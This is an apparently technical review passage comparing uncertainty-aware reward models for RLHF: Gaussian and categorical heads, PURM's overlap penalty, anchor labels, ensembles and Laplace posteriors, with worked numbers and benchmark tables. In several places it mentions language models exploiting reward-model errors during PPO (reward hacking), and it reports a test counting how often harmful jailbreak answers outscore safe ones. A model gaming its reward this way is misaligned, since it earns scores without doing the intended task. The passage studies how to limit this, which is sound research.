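Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used the Gaussian likelihood to find disagreement in the training data for language-model reward models. They attribute the disagreement to hidden context, meaning anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, a lapse of judgment or the task instructions. They intend their variance to measure only the aleatoric uncertainty that hidden context causes.

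They first showed that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the other responses. This can differ from the ranking by average benefit. Their example is a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point because the information is irrelevant to them, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2 points, but the reward model ranks it lower because 80% of users prefer the answer without it.

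A Gaussian head doesn't fix this. If only 20% of annotators prefer an answer, its predicted mean must still be the lower of the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how much the annotator cares. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit when opinions about every response have the same spread, so the variance matters when some responses are more divisive than others.

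A simulation shows the size of the effect. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its benefit is a. From 0.8 upwards, its benefit is either 2a or zero with equal probability, so the average is still a. An option at 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as a safe option at 0.4, while a safe option at 0.7 has 0.8. The ordinary model's rewards closely followed the Borda count, as predicted. The distributional models correctly gave the options above 0.8 a high variance.

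Siththaranjan and colleagues built two such models, the Gaussian version described above and a categorical version that assigns a probability to each of n evenly spaced reward levels. To predict the probability that people prefer response A to response B, the categorical version adds the probabilities of all pairs of levels in which A's is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a Gaussian, it can fit a response that people either love or hate.

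### Helpfulness labels against harmlessness labels

A test on real data used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators were told to pick the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input doesn't include the instruction, so the instruction is hidden context.

To measure how much the hidden context matters, Siththaranjan and colleagues divided the variance of the predicted means by the total variance, which also includes the average predicted variance. This ratio, called r², is 1 when the visible text accounts for all the variation in reward. For the Gaussian model it was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on both halves together. For the categorical model it also fell, from 0.63 and 0.53 on the separate halves to 0.41 on both. This drop indicates that the training captured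 the conflict between the two halves without any labels identifying it. The absolute values are less informative than the drop, since the same helpfulness data gave 0.89 with the Gaussian model and 0.63 with the categorical one.

They then tested whether the variance helps with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful answer, and they counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. They scored answers by the mean and also by the 1% quantile, which for a Gaussian is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

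| Training labels and score | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, Bradley-Terry | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, Bradley-Terry | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, Gaussian mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, Gaussian 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, categorical mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, categorical 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

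The variance clearly contains useful information here. Raters who wanted helpfulness liked the harmful answers and raters who wanted harmlessness did not, so these answers should have wide distributions and low quantiles. But the Gaussian version improves only modestly on an ordinary reward model. Its mean is worse than the Bradley-Terry score, and its quantile is only 4.8 points better and loses 1.8 points of helpfulness accuracy. The categorical version gains 11.7 points and loses 2.0. The Gaussian shape may partly explain the smaller gain, since opinions about a helpful but harmful answer probably form two clusters.

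These figures are for ranking fixed answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect a chatbot trained on the scores to inherit the same weaknesses, but training could also lead it to answers that the reward model misjudges in other ways. The conflict in HH-RLHF is also unusually clear-cut, because half the data was labelled under one set of instructions and half under another. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary disagreement between annotators is harder to detect with their mean-and-variance models.

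### PURM and its overlap measure

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, used a Gaussian model in reinforcement learning. Their model, PURM, outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation. It keeps the Bradley-Terry sigmoid and averages it over the possible rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = E[sigmoid(z)], where z is normal with mean r_A − r_B and variance s_A² + s_B²

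This average has no simple formula, so the program draws samples of z and averages their sigmoids. In the earlier example with a gap of 1 and two variances of 3.2, the average is about 63%, while Thurstone's formula gives 65%. The average is lower because the sigmoid adds noise of its own.

PURM's loss averages sigmoid(z) over draws of z before taking the logarithm, so a wide distribution moves the prediction towards 50%, which lowers the loss on pairs where annotators disagree. With only one draw per pair, the expected loss would instead be the average of −log sigmoid(z), which can only rise with the variance. The variance would then shrink towards zero, as it does in URM's sampled regression. An implementation therefore needs to average over many draws for each pair.

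Sun and colleagues don't use the standard deviation directly as the uncertainty. They argue that a standard deviation of 10 is large if other responses are 1 point away and negligible if they are 10,000 points away. They use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1:

BC = √(2·s_A·s_B / (s_A² + s_B²)) · exp(−(r_A − r_B)² / (4(s_A² + s_B²)))

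A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with a large number of other responses.

Strangely, this measure can count a response as less uncertain when its standard deviation rises or its mean moves away from the others. Suppose the other responses all have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A response with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average overlap of 0.71. The overlap falls to 0.60 if its standard deviation rises to 5, and to 0.07 if its mean rises to 6 while its standard deviation stays at 1. The effect of the mean is more worrying because an exploited reward model gives extremely high scores, and the overlap measure treats such scores as reliable unless their standard deviations are also large.

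### PURM's results

PURM works well as an ordinary reward model. Trained on four public preference datasets, it averages 79.8% across the four RewardBench categories, compared with 78.2% for a single Bradley-Terry model and 80.3% for an ensemble of five. In all four categories, it also assigns slightly higher probabilities to the correct answers than the single Bradley-Terry model does.

Sun and colleagues tested the uncertainty by reversing a growing share of the training labels. The average overlap rose until about half the labels were wrong, then fell as the model learned the reversed preference. This is sensible behaviour but weak evidence about the variance, because contradictory labels also make a plain Bradley-Terry model shrink the gaps between its scores, and smaller gaps increase the overlap even if every standard deviation stays the same.

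The same problem affects the test on unfamiliar data. Average overlap was 0.031 on ordinary chat and between 0.046 and 0.065 on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text. The model may have predicted wider distributions for the unfamiliar text, or it may just have given those responses similar means. A simple control would be to give every response the same standard deviation, so that the overlap depends only on the means.

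The PURM paper's reinforcement learning experiment split the preference data in half. One half trained the competing reward models, and the other trained a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. The experiment then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with PPO, subtracting a multiple of the overlap from PURM's mean. With a plain Bradley-Terry model, quality by this measure began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With PURM, it reached a higher peak and began to fall after about 3,000 steps. The five-model ensemble delayed the decline only slightly.

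That delay is useful, though PURM eventually failed too. The learned variance's contribution is harder to determine because the penalty also depends on how unusual a response's score is. During training, the program computes each response's overlap with up to 10,000 of the most recent responses, so a response that scores far above them gets a small penalty. The stand-in for true quality was trained on the same kind of labels, so it can't reveal errors that both halves of the data share.

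### Different variances, identical preferences

Comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, which is a problem for all these models. Fang and colleagues prove in two steps that the scale is undetermined under the Gaussian likelihood.

Adding a constant b to every mean does not change the gap r_A − r_B, so the preference probabilities stay the same, as with Bradley-Terry scores.

Now multiply every mean and every standard deviation by a positive number c. The argument of Φ becomes

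c(r_A − r_B) / √(c²s_A² + c²s_B²) = (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)

and again no preference probability changes. No amount of comparison data can tell these versions of the model apart. This is non-identifiability. Bradley-Terry rewards don't have this problem of scale, because the fixed width of the noise sets it.

The arbitrary scale matters only when developers use the model for more than predicting preferences. For example, a developer might penalise uncertainty by subtracting half the variance from the mean. The table applies this penalty to the two responses from the start of the section, before and after halving all four numbers.

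| Version | Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 1 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Original | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Halved | A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Halved | B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.219 |

The probability that an annotator prefers A is about 65% in both versions, but the penalised score ranks B first in the original and A first after halving. The ranking depends on a scale that the data did not determine. In practice, that scale depends on things like the initial weights, the regularisation and the length of training.

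Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids the flip, because the standard deviation scales with the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, A and B score 0.4 and 0.25 originally, and 0.2 and 0.125 after halving. The 1% quantile preserves the ranking for the same reason. The scale still matters in reinforcement learning, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the strength η of the KL penalty. The effect of a fixed cut-off, such as discarding every response with a variance above 1, also depends on the scale.

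Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so a model could use a different b and c for every prompt and still predict the same preferences. The variances for a medical question and a poem might then be in different units. Applying the same shift and rescaling to every prompt leaves r² and the average overlap unchanged, but using a separate shift and rescaling for each prompt can change both, because both measures combine responses to different prompts.

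Comparing more responses per prompt would help somewhat. With two responses, the data give one preference probability for four unknowns, a mean and a variance for each response. With five responses, they give ten probabilities for ten unknowns, and only eight of these need to be determined because the shift and the scale are arbitrary. This is usually enough to determine the relative variances within the prompt. With only one pair per prompt, as in HelpSteer2, the model has to learn the variances entirely from patterns across prompts.

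PURM isn't exactly scale-free, because its sigmoid adds noise of a fixed width. But that noise is very hard to tell apart from the Gaussian noise using comparison data. A gap of 1 between the means with no variance gives a preference probability of 73.1%, and a gap of 2 with a variance of 3.8 for each response gives about 72.9%. A developer would need a very large number of comparisons to detect the difference.

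### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with a second kind of label. Each response gets two anchor labels, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and one for whether it is above a high threshold τ₂, which together sort responses into bad, normal and good. Under the Gaussian model, the probability that a response's quality is above a threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s).

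With thresholds at −1 and 1, the original version of response A (mean 1, standard deviation 1.2) passes the low threshold 95% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. The halved version passes them 99% and 20% of the time, so the two versions predict different labels even though they predict the same comparisons.

One can also work backwards from the two passing probabilities, q₁ and q₂. Let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Then

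s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose 19 out of 20 annotators call a response at least normal and 10 out of 20 call it good. Then z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0, so s = 2/1.645, or about 1.216, and r = −1 + 1.216 × 1.645, or about 1. A single threshold would fix the shift but not the scale, because multiplying the distance from the threshold and the standard deviation by the same number would leave the probability unchanged.

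The closed form fails when every annotator gives the same label, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. Fang and colleagues instead train with a likelihood that pools information across responses. The probabilities of bad, normal and good are 1 − q₁, q₁ − q₂ and q₂, and the anchor loss is the negative log probability of the observed label. They add 0.1 times this loss to the Gaussian comparison loss.

Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and standard deviations converge to the true ones, at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller dataset. If the thresholds are too close together, the second label adds little to the first, and if they are extreme, almost every response gets the same label. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the quality scores.

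### What the anchors improved

The existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them using three models. One was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The other two were DeepSeek's language models V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which graded each response on six qualities, such as factual correctness and completeness. The researchers then cut each model's scores at the two percentiles.

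The training data came from four datasets with several votes per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM, where the votes come from ten reward models instead of people. It excluded pairs with tied votes, which removed some of the most divisive examples. The table shows selected RewardBench accuracies for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | MultiPref, 3B | HelpSteer3, 3B | MultiPref, 8B | HelpSteer2, 8B |
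|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 87.1% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 75.9% | 77.7% | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Gaussian, V4-Pro anchors | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 88.8% |
| Gaussian, V4-Flash anchors | 80.4% | 83.8% | 83.1% | 87.6% |

Without anchors, the 3-billion-parameter Gaussian model performs about as well as Bradley-Terry, though it does better on MultiPref. The 1-billion-parameter Gaussian model does worse than soft-label Bradley-Terry on three of the four datasets. So adding a variance output doesn't reliably improve accuracy on its own.

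The anchors help a lot in most columns, but hardly at all for the 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2. The gains are less consistent on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, where the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scores 59.3% with soft-label Bradley-Terry but 56.3% with Skywork anchors.

The gains may not come from fixing the scale. The anchor labels contain a lot of information about which responses are good, and none of the baselines was trained on them. The Skywork model that supplied some of them scores 93.1% on RewardBench, 11 points more than the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with its labels. A fairer baseline would be a model with one fixed standard deviation, trained on the same comparisons and anchor labels. If it did as well, the improvement would be ordinary distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Half of the anchor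 labels give nearly the full benefit, which fits either explanation.

Fang and colleagues have some more direct evidence about the variance. On HelpSteer2, the plain Gaussian model's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and the anchors weakened the correlation. Applying the same shift and rescaling to every prompt can't have caused the correlation, because neither changes a correlation. A different scale for each prompt could have caused it by making means and standard deviations grow together. But the correlation might also arise because good responses are more divisive, or because the two heads rely on the same features of the text.

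They also used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to optimise a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, as the gold standard. In best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses, the anchored models selected better responses than all the baselines. In PPO, policies trained with the anchored models kept high gold scores throughout training, while the scores of those trained with the plain Gaussian model or the majority-vote Bradley-Terry model quickly fell. So a variance output alone did not make the reward model safer to optimise. As with RewardBench, the anchored models had the advantage of a second teacher.

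### Errors that come with the anchors

The proof assumes that an anchor label reflects one person's opinion, drawn from the same distribution as the opinions behind the comparisons. Fang and colleagues' simulation meets this assumption, and the anchored model recovers both the mean and the standard deviation. But in the experiments on real datasets, each response has one score from one model. The Skywork model always gives the same text the same score, and the DeepSeek judges run at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from their answers. These labels contain no disagreement between people. If the new reward model could predict them perfectly, the anchor loss would push its standard deviations towards zero. The anchor loss therefore fits the standard deviation mostly to how hard the other model's grades are to predict, and information about human disagreement comes only from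 the comparison loss.

Anchors also carry over their source's systematic errors. Suppose an AI judge overrates long answers by half a point. More long answers then pass both thresholds. In the closed form, each one's estimated mean rises by exactly half a point while its standard deviation stays the same, so the variance doesn't reveal the error. The comparisons may counteract this error, but they will reinforce it if human annotators also favour long answers.

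In the simulation, the anchored model still beat the plain Gaussian model when up to 40% of the anchor labels were wrong. However, those errors mostly cancelled out because they were random, whereas errors caused by a judge's preference for length or a certain tone would not. The judges are told to ignore length, style and position when grading, but they may not always comply.

The safer option is to ask several annotators whether each response in a subset of the data is acceptable and whether it is excellent. This is less work than collecting a full set of ratings, and the answers would contain real disagreement. HelpSteer2's annotators already rated every response, so a developer could set the thresholds on their individual ratings instead of the released averages.

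## Combining several Gaussian heads, ensembles and Bayesian posteriors

The variance of a Gaussian head describes how far labels spread around the predicted mean, not how much that mean would change if the head had been trained on different data. To estimate that change, developers either train several heads and measure how much their predictions differ, or compute a posterior over the weights of one model. Papers on reward models call both approaches Bayesian, although training several heads doesn't require a posterior.

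### Why one head is not enough

Likelihood training leads to the same predicted variance whether a response has five ratings or 500 with the same spread, even though the average of 500 is ten times more precise. The variance output therefore can't reflect how many ratings there were.

The training data contain no ratings for an unfamiliar response. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well but give different predictions for this response, and training finds only one of them. A second head trained from different initial weights, or on a different sample of the data, will usually end up at another setting. If the two heads predict means that are far apart, the data don't determine the reward and neither mean is very reliable.

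Agreement between heads is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because heads trained on the same labels can all make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that ensembles reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, but do not eliminate it.

### Splitting the total variance

Take K heads, where head k predicts a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k². Pick a head at random and draw a reward r from its Gaussian. The average of r is μ̄, the average of the K means. For head k alone, the average of r² is σ_k² + μ_k². Averaging this over the heads and subtracting μ̄² gives the total variance:

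Var(r) = (1/K) Σ σ_k² + [(1/K) Σ μ_k² − μ̄²]

The sum on the left is the average of the heads' variances. The bracket is the variance of their means.

Suppose three heads predict means of 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0 and variances of 0.25, 0.36 and 0.49. The variances average 0.37. The means average 1.8, and their squared distances from 1.8 are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.35. The total variance is the sum of the two unrounded averages, 0.71, which gives a standard deviation of 0.84. About half of the total variance is the average variance the heads predict, and the other half comes from disagreement between their means.

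*RewardUQ* gives the general form of this split, in which the average of the heads' variances is the aleatoric part and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. But the average variance measures disagreement between annotators only if the heads were trained on individual ratings with the Gaussian likelihood.

The variance of the means is also a rough estimate when K is small. *RewardUQ* divides by K − 1 instead of K, which corrects a tendency to underestimate and gives 0.52 instead of 0.35 in the example. Even so, if the heads' means are independent normal draws, the 95% range for the estimate is 0.03 to 3.7 times the true variance with three heads, and 0.12 to 2.8 times with five. A small ensemble can show that one kind of prompt is less familiar than another on average, but its disagreement about a single response is mostly noise.

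### Getting the heads to differ

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) compares three designs. The first uses the most compute and memory. It trains several complete reward models from different random seeds and loads all of them to score a response. The second uses the least, because all members share one language model and each adds only its own linear layer. The third falls between them. Its members also share a language model, but each has its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training only the adapters worked poorly because the shared model had not been trained to predict rewards, so the recipe first fine-tunes the shared model on part of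 the preference data.

*RewardUQ* also includes Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one network. This method switches off a random part of the embedding on each scoring pass and measures how much the scores vary between passes.

Linear heads take little compute, but the differences between their predictions may not reflect real uncertainty. On frozen features, the Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on large weights has a single minimum, so heads trained to convergence on the same data end up with the same weights, whatever their seeds. *RewardUQ* instead trains small multi-layer heads and penalises each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. Weights that the data don't constrain stay near their starting values, so the heads' predictions still differ on unfamiliar inputs.

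Ensembles whose members share one language model have had mixed results. According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that separate linear heads on one language model improved calibration significantly, but that the improvement correlated only weakly with performance on summarisation. According to the summary in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024), LoRA ensembles were about as good as full ensembles in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little.

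### Centring rewards before comparing members

Ensemble members trained on comparisons need one more step, because comparisons don't determine the constant offset in each member's rewards. The offset is harmless in a single reward model, but in an ensemble, differences between the members' offsets look like disagreement.

Suppose one ensemble member gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 6 and 5. Both predict that 73% of annotators prefer A, yet the standard deviation across the two members is 3.5 for each response. Subtracting each member's average over the pair removes this disagreement, because both members then give rewards of 0.5 and −0.5.

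*RewardUQ* centres the rewards during training by adding a penalty proportional to (r_A + r_B)² for every training pair, which is lowest when the two rewards are equal and opposite. It calls this a crucial step that developers often overlook. Because the penalty applies to each pair, it also discourages members from adding a different constant to their rewards for each prompt. Subtracting one overall average per member would not remove these constants. If the members are already trained, a developer can score several responses to the same prompt and subtract each member's average for that prompt, or measure disagreement about the gap r_A − r_B, in which the constant cancels.

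The constants can be large. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) scored HH-RLHF with five reward models built on different language models. The models' average rewards ranged from −1.0 to 6.7, and their standard deviations from 2.6 to 4.5. They therefore subtracted each model's mean and divided by its standard deviation before combining the rewards. The division matters because these models also differ in scale.

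Members trained on ratings don't need centring, because the rating scale fixes both the constant and the unit.

### URME's largest gap and largest variance

URME, the ensemble version of URM, consists of three URMs trained on HelpSteer2's ratings. They have different random seeds, head initialisations and mini-batches. Lou and colleagues measure its uncertainty in two ways, and neither is the split above:

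u₁ = the largest gap between the rewards of any two members

u₂ = the largest value of ‖Σ‖ among the members

Here Σ is a member's covariance matrix. URM treats the attributes as independent, so the norm ‖Σ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared attribute variances. With a single attribute, the norm is the variance. For the three heads in the earlier example, u₁ is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4 and u₂ is 0.49.

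The gap u₁ measures epistemic uncertainty, but it tends to grow with the number of members. If the means are draws from a normal distribution, the largest gap averages 1.7 standard deviations with three members and 3.1 with ten, so a threshold chosen for one ensemble won't suit a larger one. The gap is also best computed from the predicted means, because sampled rewards would add each head's own variance to it.

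Lou and colleagues take u₂ from earlier work on reinforcement learning and describe it as capturing both kinds of uncertainty, but its formula doesn't include the means. If the three heads predicted 2, 20 and −10 with the same variances as before, u₂ would still be 0.49. It rises for an unfamiliar response only if at least one head happens to predict a large variance there.

Both measures were much larger on the multiplication questions than on examples from HelpSteer2, but this is the same weak comparison that Lou and colleagues used for URM. Their filtering test is more useful. On 2,000 held-out prompts, removing responses with a large u₁ raised accuracy on the rest. They also used URM and URME for best-of-n sampling, and with both, the win rate of Llama3-8B-Instruct against reference answers rose with n. They don't describe an uncertainty penalty in that test, so it is evidence only about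 the means.

### Five heads that learn from one reward model

Yan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on URM, call their model a Bayesian Reward Model Ensemble (BRME). It has five heads on a shared LLaMa3-8B-Instruct, and each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation.

Training has two stages. They first train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one head on preference pairs. For each pair, this model predicts a probability p̂ that response A beats response B. The five new heads then learn to match the targets

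t_A = c(p̂ − ½) and t_B = c(½ − p̂)

where c sets the scale. With c = 10 and p̂ = 0.73, the targets are 2.3 and −2.3. Each pair goes to one randomly chosen head, so each head learns from a fifth of the data. Training uses the same sampled regression as URM, with these targets in place of ratings.

The targets are centred on zero, so the heads share a constant and a scale. But the targets don't depend on the annotator's choice, and swapping the human label on a pair in the second stage would leave both unchanged. All five heads therefore learn from the same teacher, and their disagreement shows how well a fifth of the data determines the teacher's scores, not how well the human labels determine the right reward. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't entirely prevent reward hacking on prompts where all the heads make similar errors.

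### Mixing the nominal and the worst-case reward

For each response, the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation serves as the nominal reward, the best single guess. Yan and colleagues then train the language model on a mixture:

J = λ · J_nominal + (1 − λ) · J_worst

J_nominal is the usual KL-penalized training objective with the nominal reward. J_worst is the same objective with whichever reward function in the ensemble gives the lowest total. Setting λ = 1 gives standard RLHF with the nominal reward, and λ = 0 uses only J_worst. The experiments seem to take the lowest reward separately for each response, which is stricter than choosing one worst head for the whole language model.

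In the three-head example, the head with the smallest standard deviation (0.5) predicts 2.0, and the lowest prediction is 1.0. With λ = 0.4, the mixed reward is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.4, compared with a plain average of 1.8.

They chose a mixture because they expected the worst case alone to be too conservative. They tested it on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt had one correct response and the annotator made no mistakes. A single reward model still learned the wrong rewards for some prompt-response pairs, because the comparisons didn't cover all of them. Adding three more reward models with different seeds and setting λ = 0.4 led to the optimal policy.

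They then trained LLaMa3-8B-Instruct with PPO for 800 steps at six values of λ and tested it on 16 benchmark tasks. The table shows the results for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and the unweighted average of the 15 tasks scored by accuracy. The average leaves out EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, partly because the starting model's score before PPO differs between the 200-step results (61.7) and the 800-step results (64.9).

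| Training | Average of 15 tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | 33.2% |
| λ = 0, worst case only | 64.0% | 35.7% |
| λ = 0.2 | 64.0% | 35.7% |
| λ = 0.4 | 64.1% | 36.2% |
| λ = 0.6 | 63.9% | 36.4% |
| λ = 0.8 | 63.7% | 33.9% |
| λ = 1, nominal only | 63.0% | 31.5% |

Yan and colleagues report average gains over standard RLHF of 2.42% at λ = 0.4 and 2.03% at λ = 0.6. These appear to be relative gains, because the averages differ by only 1.1 and 0.9 percentage points. GSM8K accounts for almost a third of the difference at λ = 0.4.

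After 800 steps, the worst case alone did almost as well as the best mixture. Mixing helped more early on, with averages after 200 steps of 63.6% for λ = 0.6, 63.1% for the worst case alone and 62.8% for the nominal reward alone. So most of the gain in the longer run seems to have come from pessimism. These differences are small, and Yan and colleagues give one result per setting without error bars. The benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about whether the language model exploited the reward model.

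Two further experiments support some caution in scoring. Training on the lowest of the five rewards beat training on the highest in 12 of the 16 tasks and lost in three. Yan and colleagues also replaced the heads' rewards with random draws from a standard normal distribution for 200 steps. Performance fell most with random rewards, less with the lowest of five random rewards and least with a constant reward of zero. They conclude that taking the minimum protects the language model when the reward model fails completely, but the lowest of five such draws is just weaker noise, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. The average of five has a standard deviation of 0.45, so by the same reasoning averaging should be even safer.

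### Whether the smallest standard deviation marks the best head

The choice of nominal reward assumes that the head with the smallest standard deviation is the most reliable. BRME's training gives little reason to expect this. As in URM, sampled regression pushes σ towards zero however large the error in the mean. If two heads start with the same σ and receive the same updates, σ shrinks equally in both, even if one mean is off by 0.1 and the other by 3.

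Yan and colleagues derive this shrinkage and argue that a small σ indicates confidence because σ falls during training. Lou and colleagues similarly read a small σ as a sign of familiarity. Familiarity might separate ordinary prompts from strange ones, but it is much less useful for choosing between heads, because the pairs are assigned at random and each head sees about the same number of similar examples. The remaining differences between heads probably depend largely on the initial weights and the order of training.

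Likelihood training would make σ respond to errors, but picking the head with the smallest σ would still be risky. Suppose five heads each estimate a variance from five ratings, and the true variance is 1. The smallest of the five estimates is typically about 0.25. The rule would favour the head whose annotators happened to agree most, even though its mean is no more accurate than the others'.

The nominal head was correct on 75.6% of held-out preference pairs, compared with 74.5% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Yan and colleagues give no accuracy for a randomly chosen head or for the average of all five, so the gain may not come from the selection rule. Comparing the nominal head with both before using the rule would help show whether it does.

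"Bayesian" in BRME's name refers to the Gaussian output of each head. The method has no prior over the weights and computes no posterior, so it is an ensemble.

### A posterior over a linear head

A Bayesian approach starts from a prior, a distribution over weights before any data, and uses the data to narrow it. The simplest version, which *RewardUQ* includes in its comparison, keeps the language model fixed and learns a distribution over the weights of a linear head. The language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding z, and the reward is θᵀz, where θ is the vector of the head's weights.

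1. The prior is θ ~ N(0, λ⁻¹I). Each weight is independently normal with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.
2. Multiplying the prior by the Bradley-Terry probability of every observed choice gives the posterior, up to a constant. It isn't Gaussian and has no simple formula.
3. Ordinary training with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² finds the peak of the posterior, θ_MAP.
4. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the peak and matches its curvature there. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior.

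For comparisons, the curvature is

H = Σ w (z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ + λI

with one term for each training pair. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference, so it is never more than 0.25. Each comparison adds curvature in the direction in which its two embeddings differ. A direction with no comparisons keeps the prior's curvature λ. The reward of a new response is then Gaussian with mean θ_MAPᵀz and standard deviation

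√(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Suppose the embeddings have two features and λ = 1. The data contain 25 comparisons in which the responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Setting every w to 1 gives H = diag(26, 1). For a response with embedding (1, 0), the standard deviation is 1/√26, or about 0.20. For (0, 1) it is 1.0, the same as before training, because the compared responses never differ in the second feature. A single Gaussian head doesn't provide a standard deviation that falls with relevant data and stays high without them.

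*RewardUQ* leaves out the weights w because they change whenever θ changes, and recomputing H takes a lot of compute when new labels keep arriving. Leaving them out makes the standard deviations too small. Even if all 25 comparisons had a predicted preference of 50%, where w is largest, the correct value would be 1/√7.25, or 0.37, not 0.20. The standard deviations are best read as relative measures that still need rescaling. Without the weights, H also depends only on which pairs the annotators compared, so reversing half of the labels at random would leave every standard deviation unchanged.

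Steps 3 and 4 also have to use the same prior strength. H sums over the comparisons, so if the training loss averages over n comparisons, the matching penalty is (λ/2n)‖θ‖².

Centring matters here too, because uncertainty from features of a shared prompt cancels when two responses are compared. Suppose responses A and B have embeddings (1, 1) and (0, 1), where the second feature comes from the prompt. Their rewards have standard deviations of 1.02 and 1.0, but the standard deviation of r_A − r_B is only 0.20. To judge whether the model can rank two responses to the same prompt, a developer should use z_A − z_B in place of z in the formula.

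An ensemble may need more than different random seeds to give answers similar to the posterior's. Suppose the data in the example were 25 ratings with a noise variance of 1. Each head starts from a random draw from the prior, and a penalty of strength 1 pulls it back towards that start. In the first direction, a head ends up at (25 × the data's estimate + its starting value)/26. If all heads use the same data, only their starting values differ, and the spread between heads is 1/26, or 0.04. If each head gets its own fresh sample of the data, the estimates also differ, and the spread rises to 0.20, the same as the posterior's. So an ensemble that varies only the seeds can be overconfident where data are plentiful, and training on resampled data helps.

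The main assumption behind a linear head is that the embedding is good enough. If two responses differ only in a factual error that the language model doesn't represent, their embeddings are nearly the same, so the head predicts nearly the same reward and standard deviation for both. The posterior covers uncertainty about how to weight the features but not about whether they are the right ones.

### Laplace-LoRA

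Yang and colleagues extend the method to weights inside the language model. They fine-tune a reward model with LoRA in the usual way, then fit a Gaussian posterior to the adapter weights using Laplace-LoRA, a technique some of them had developed earlier for language models in general.

A network's output isn't linear in its inner weights, so they approximate it with a straight line around the trained values:

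r(θ) ≈ r(θ_MAP) + gᵀ(θ − θ_MAP)

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. With posterior covariance S, the variance of the reward is gᵀSg. This is the formula for the linear head again, with the gradient in place of the embedding. The mean is still the original model's reward, so the method can add uncertainty to a trained model without changing its predictions.

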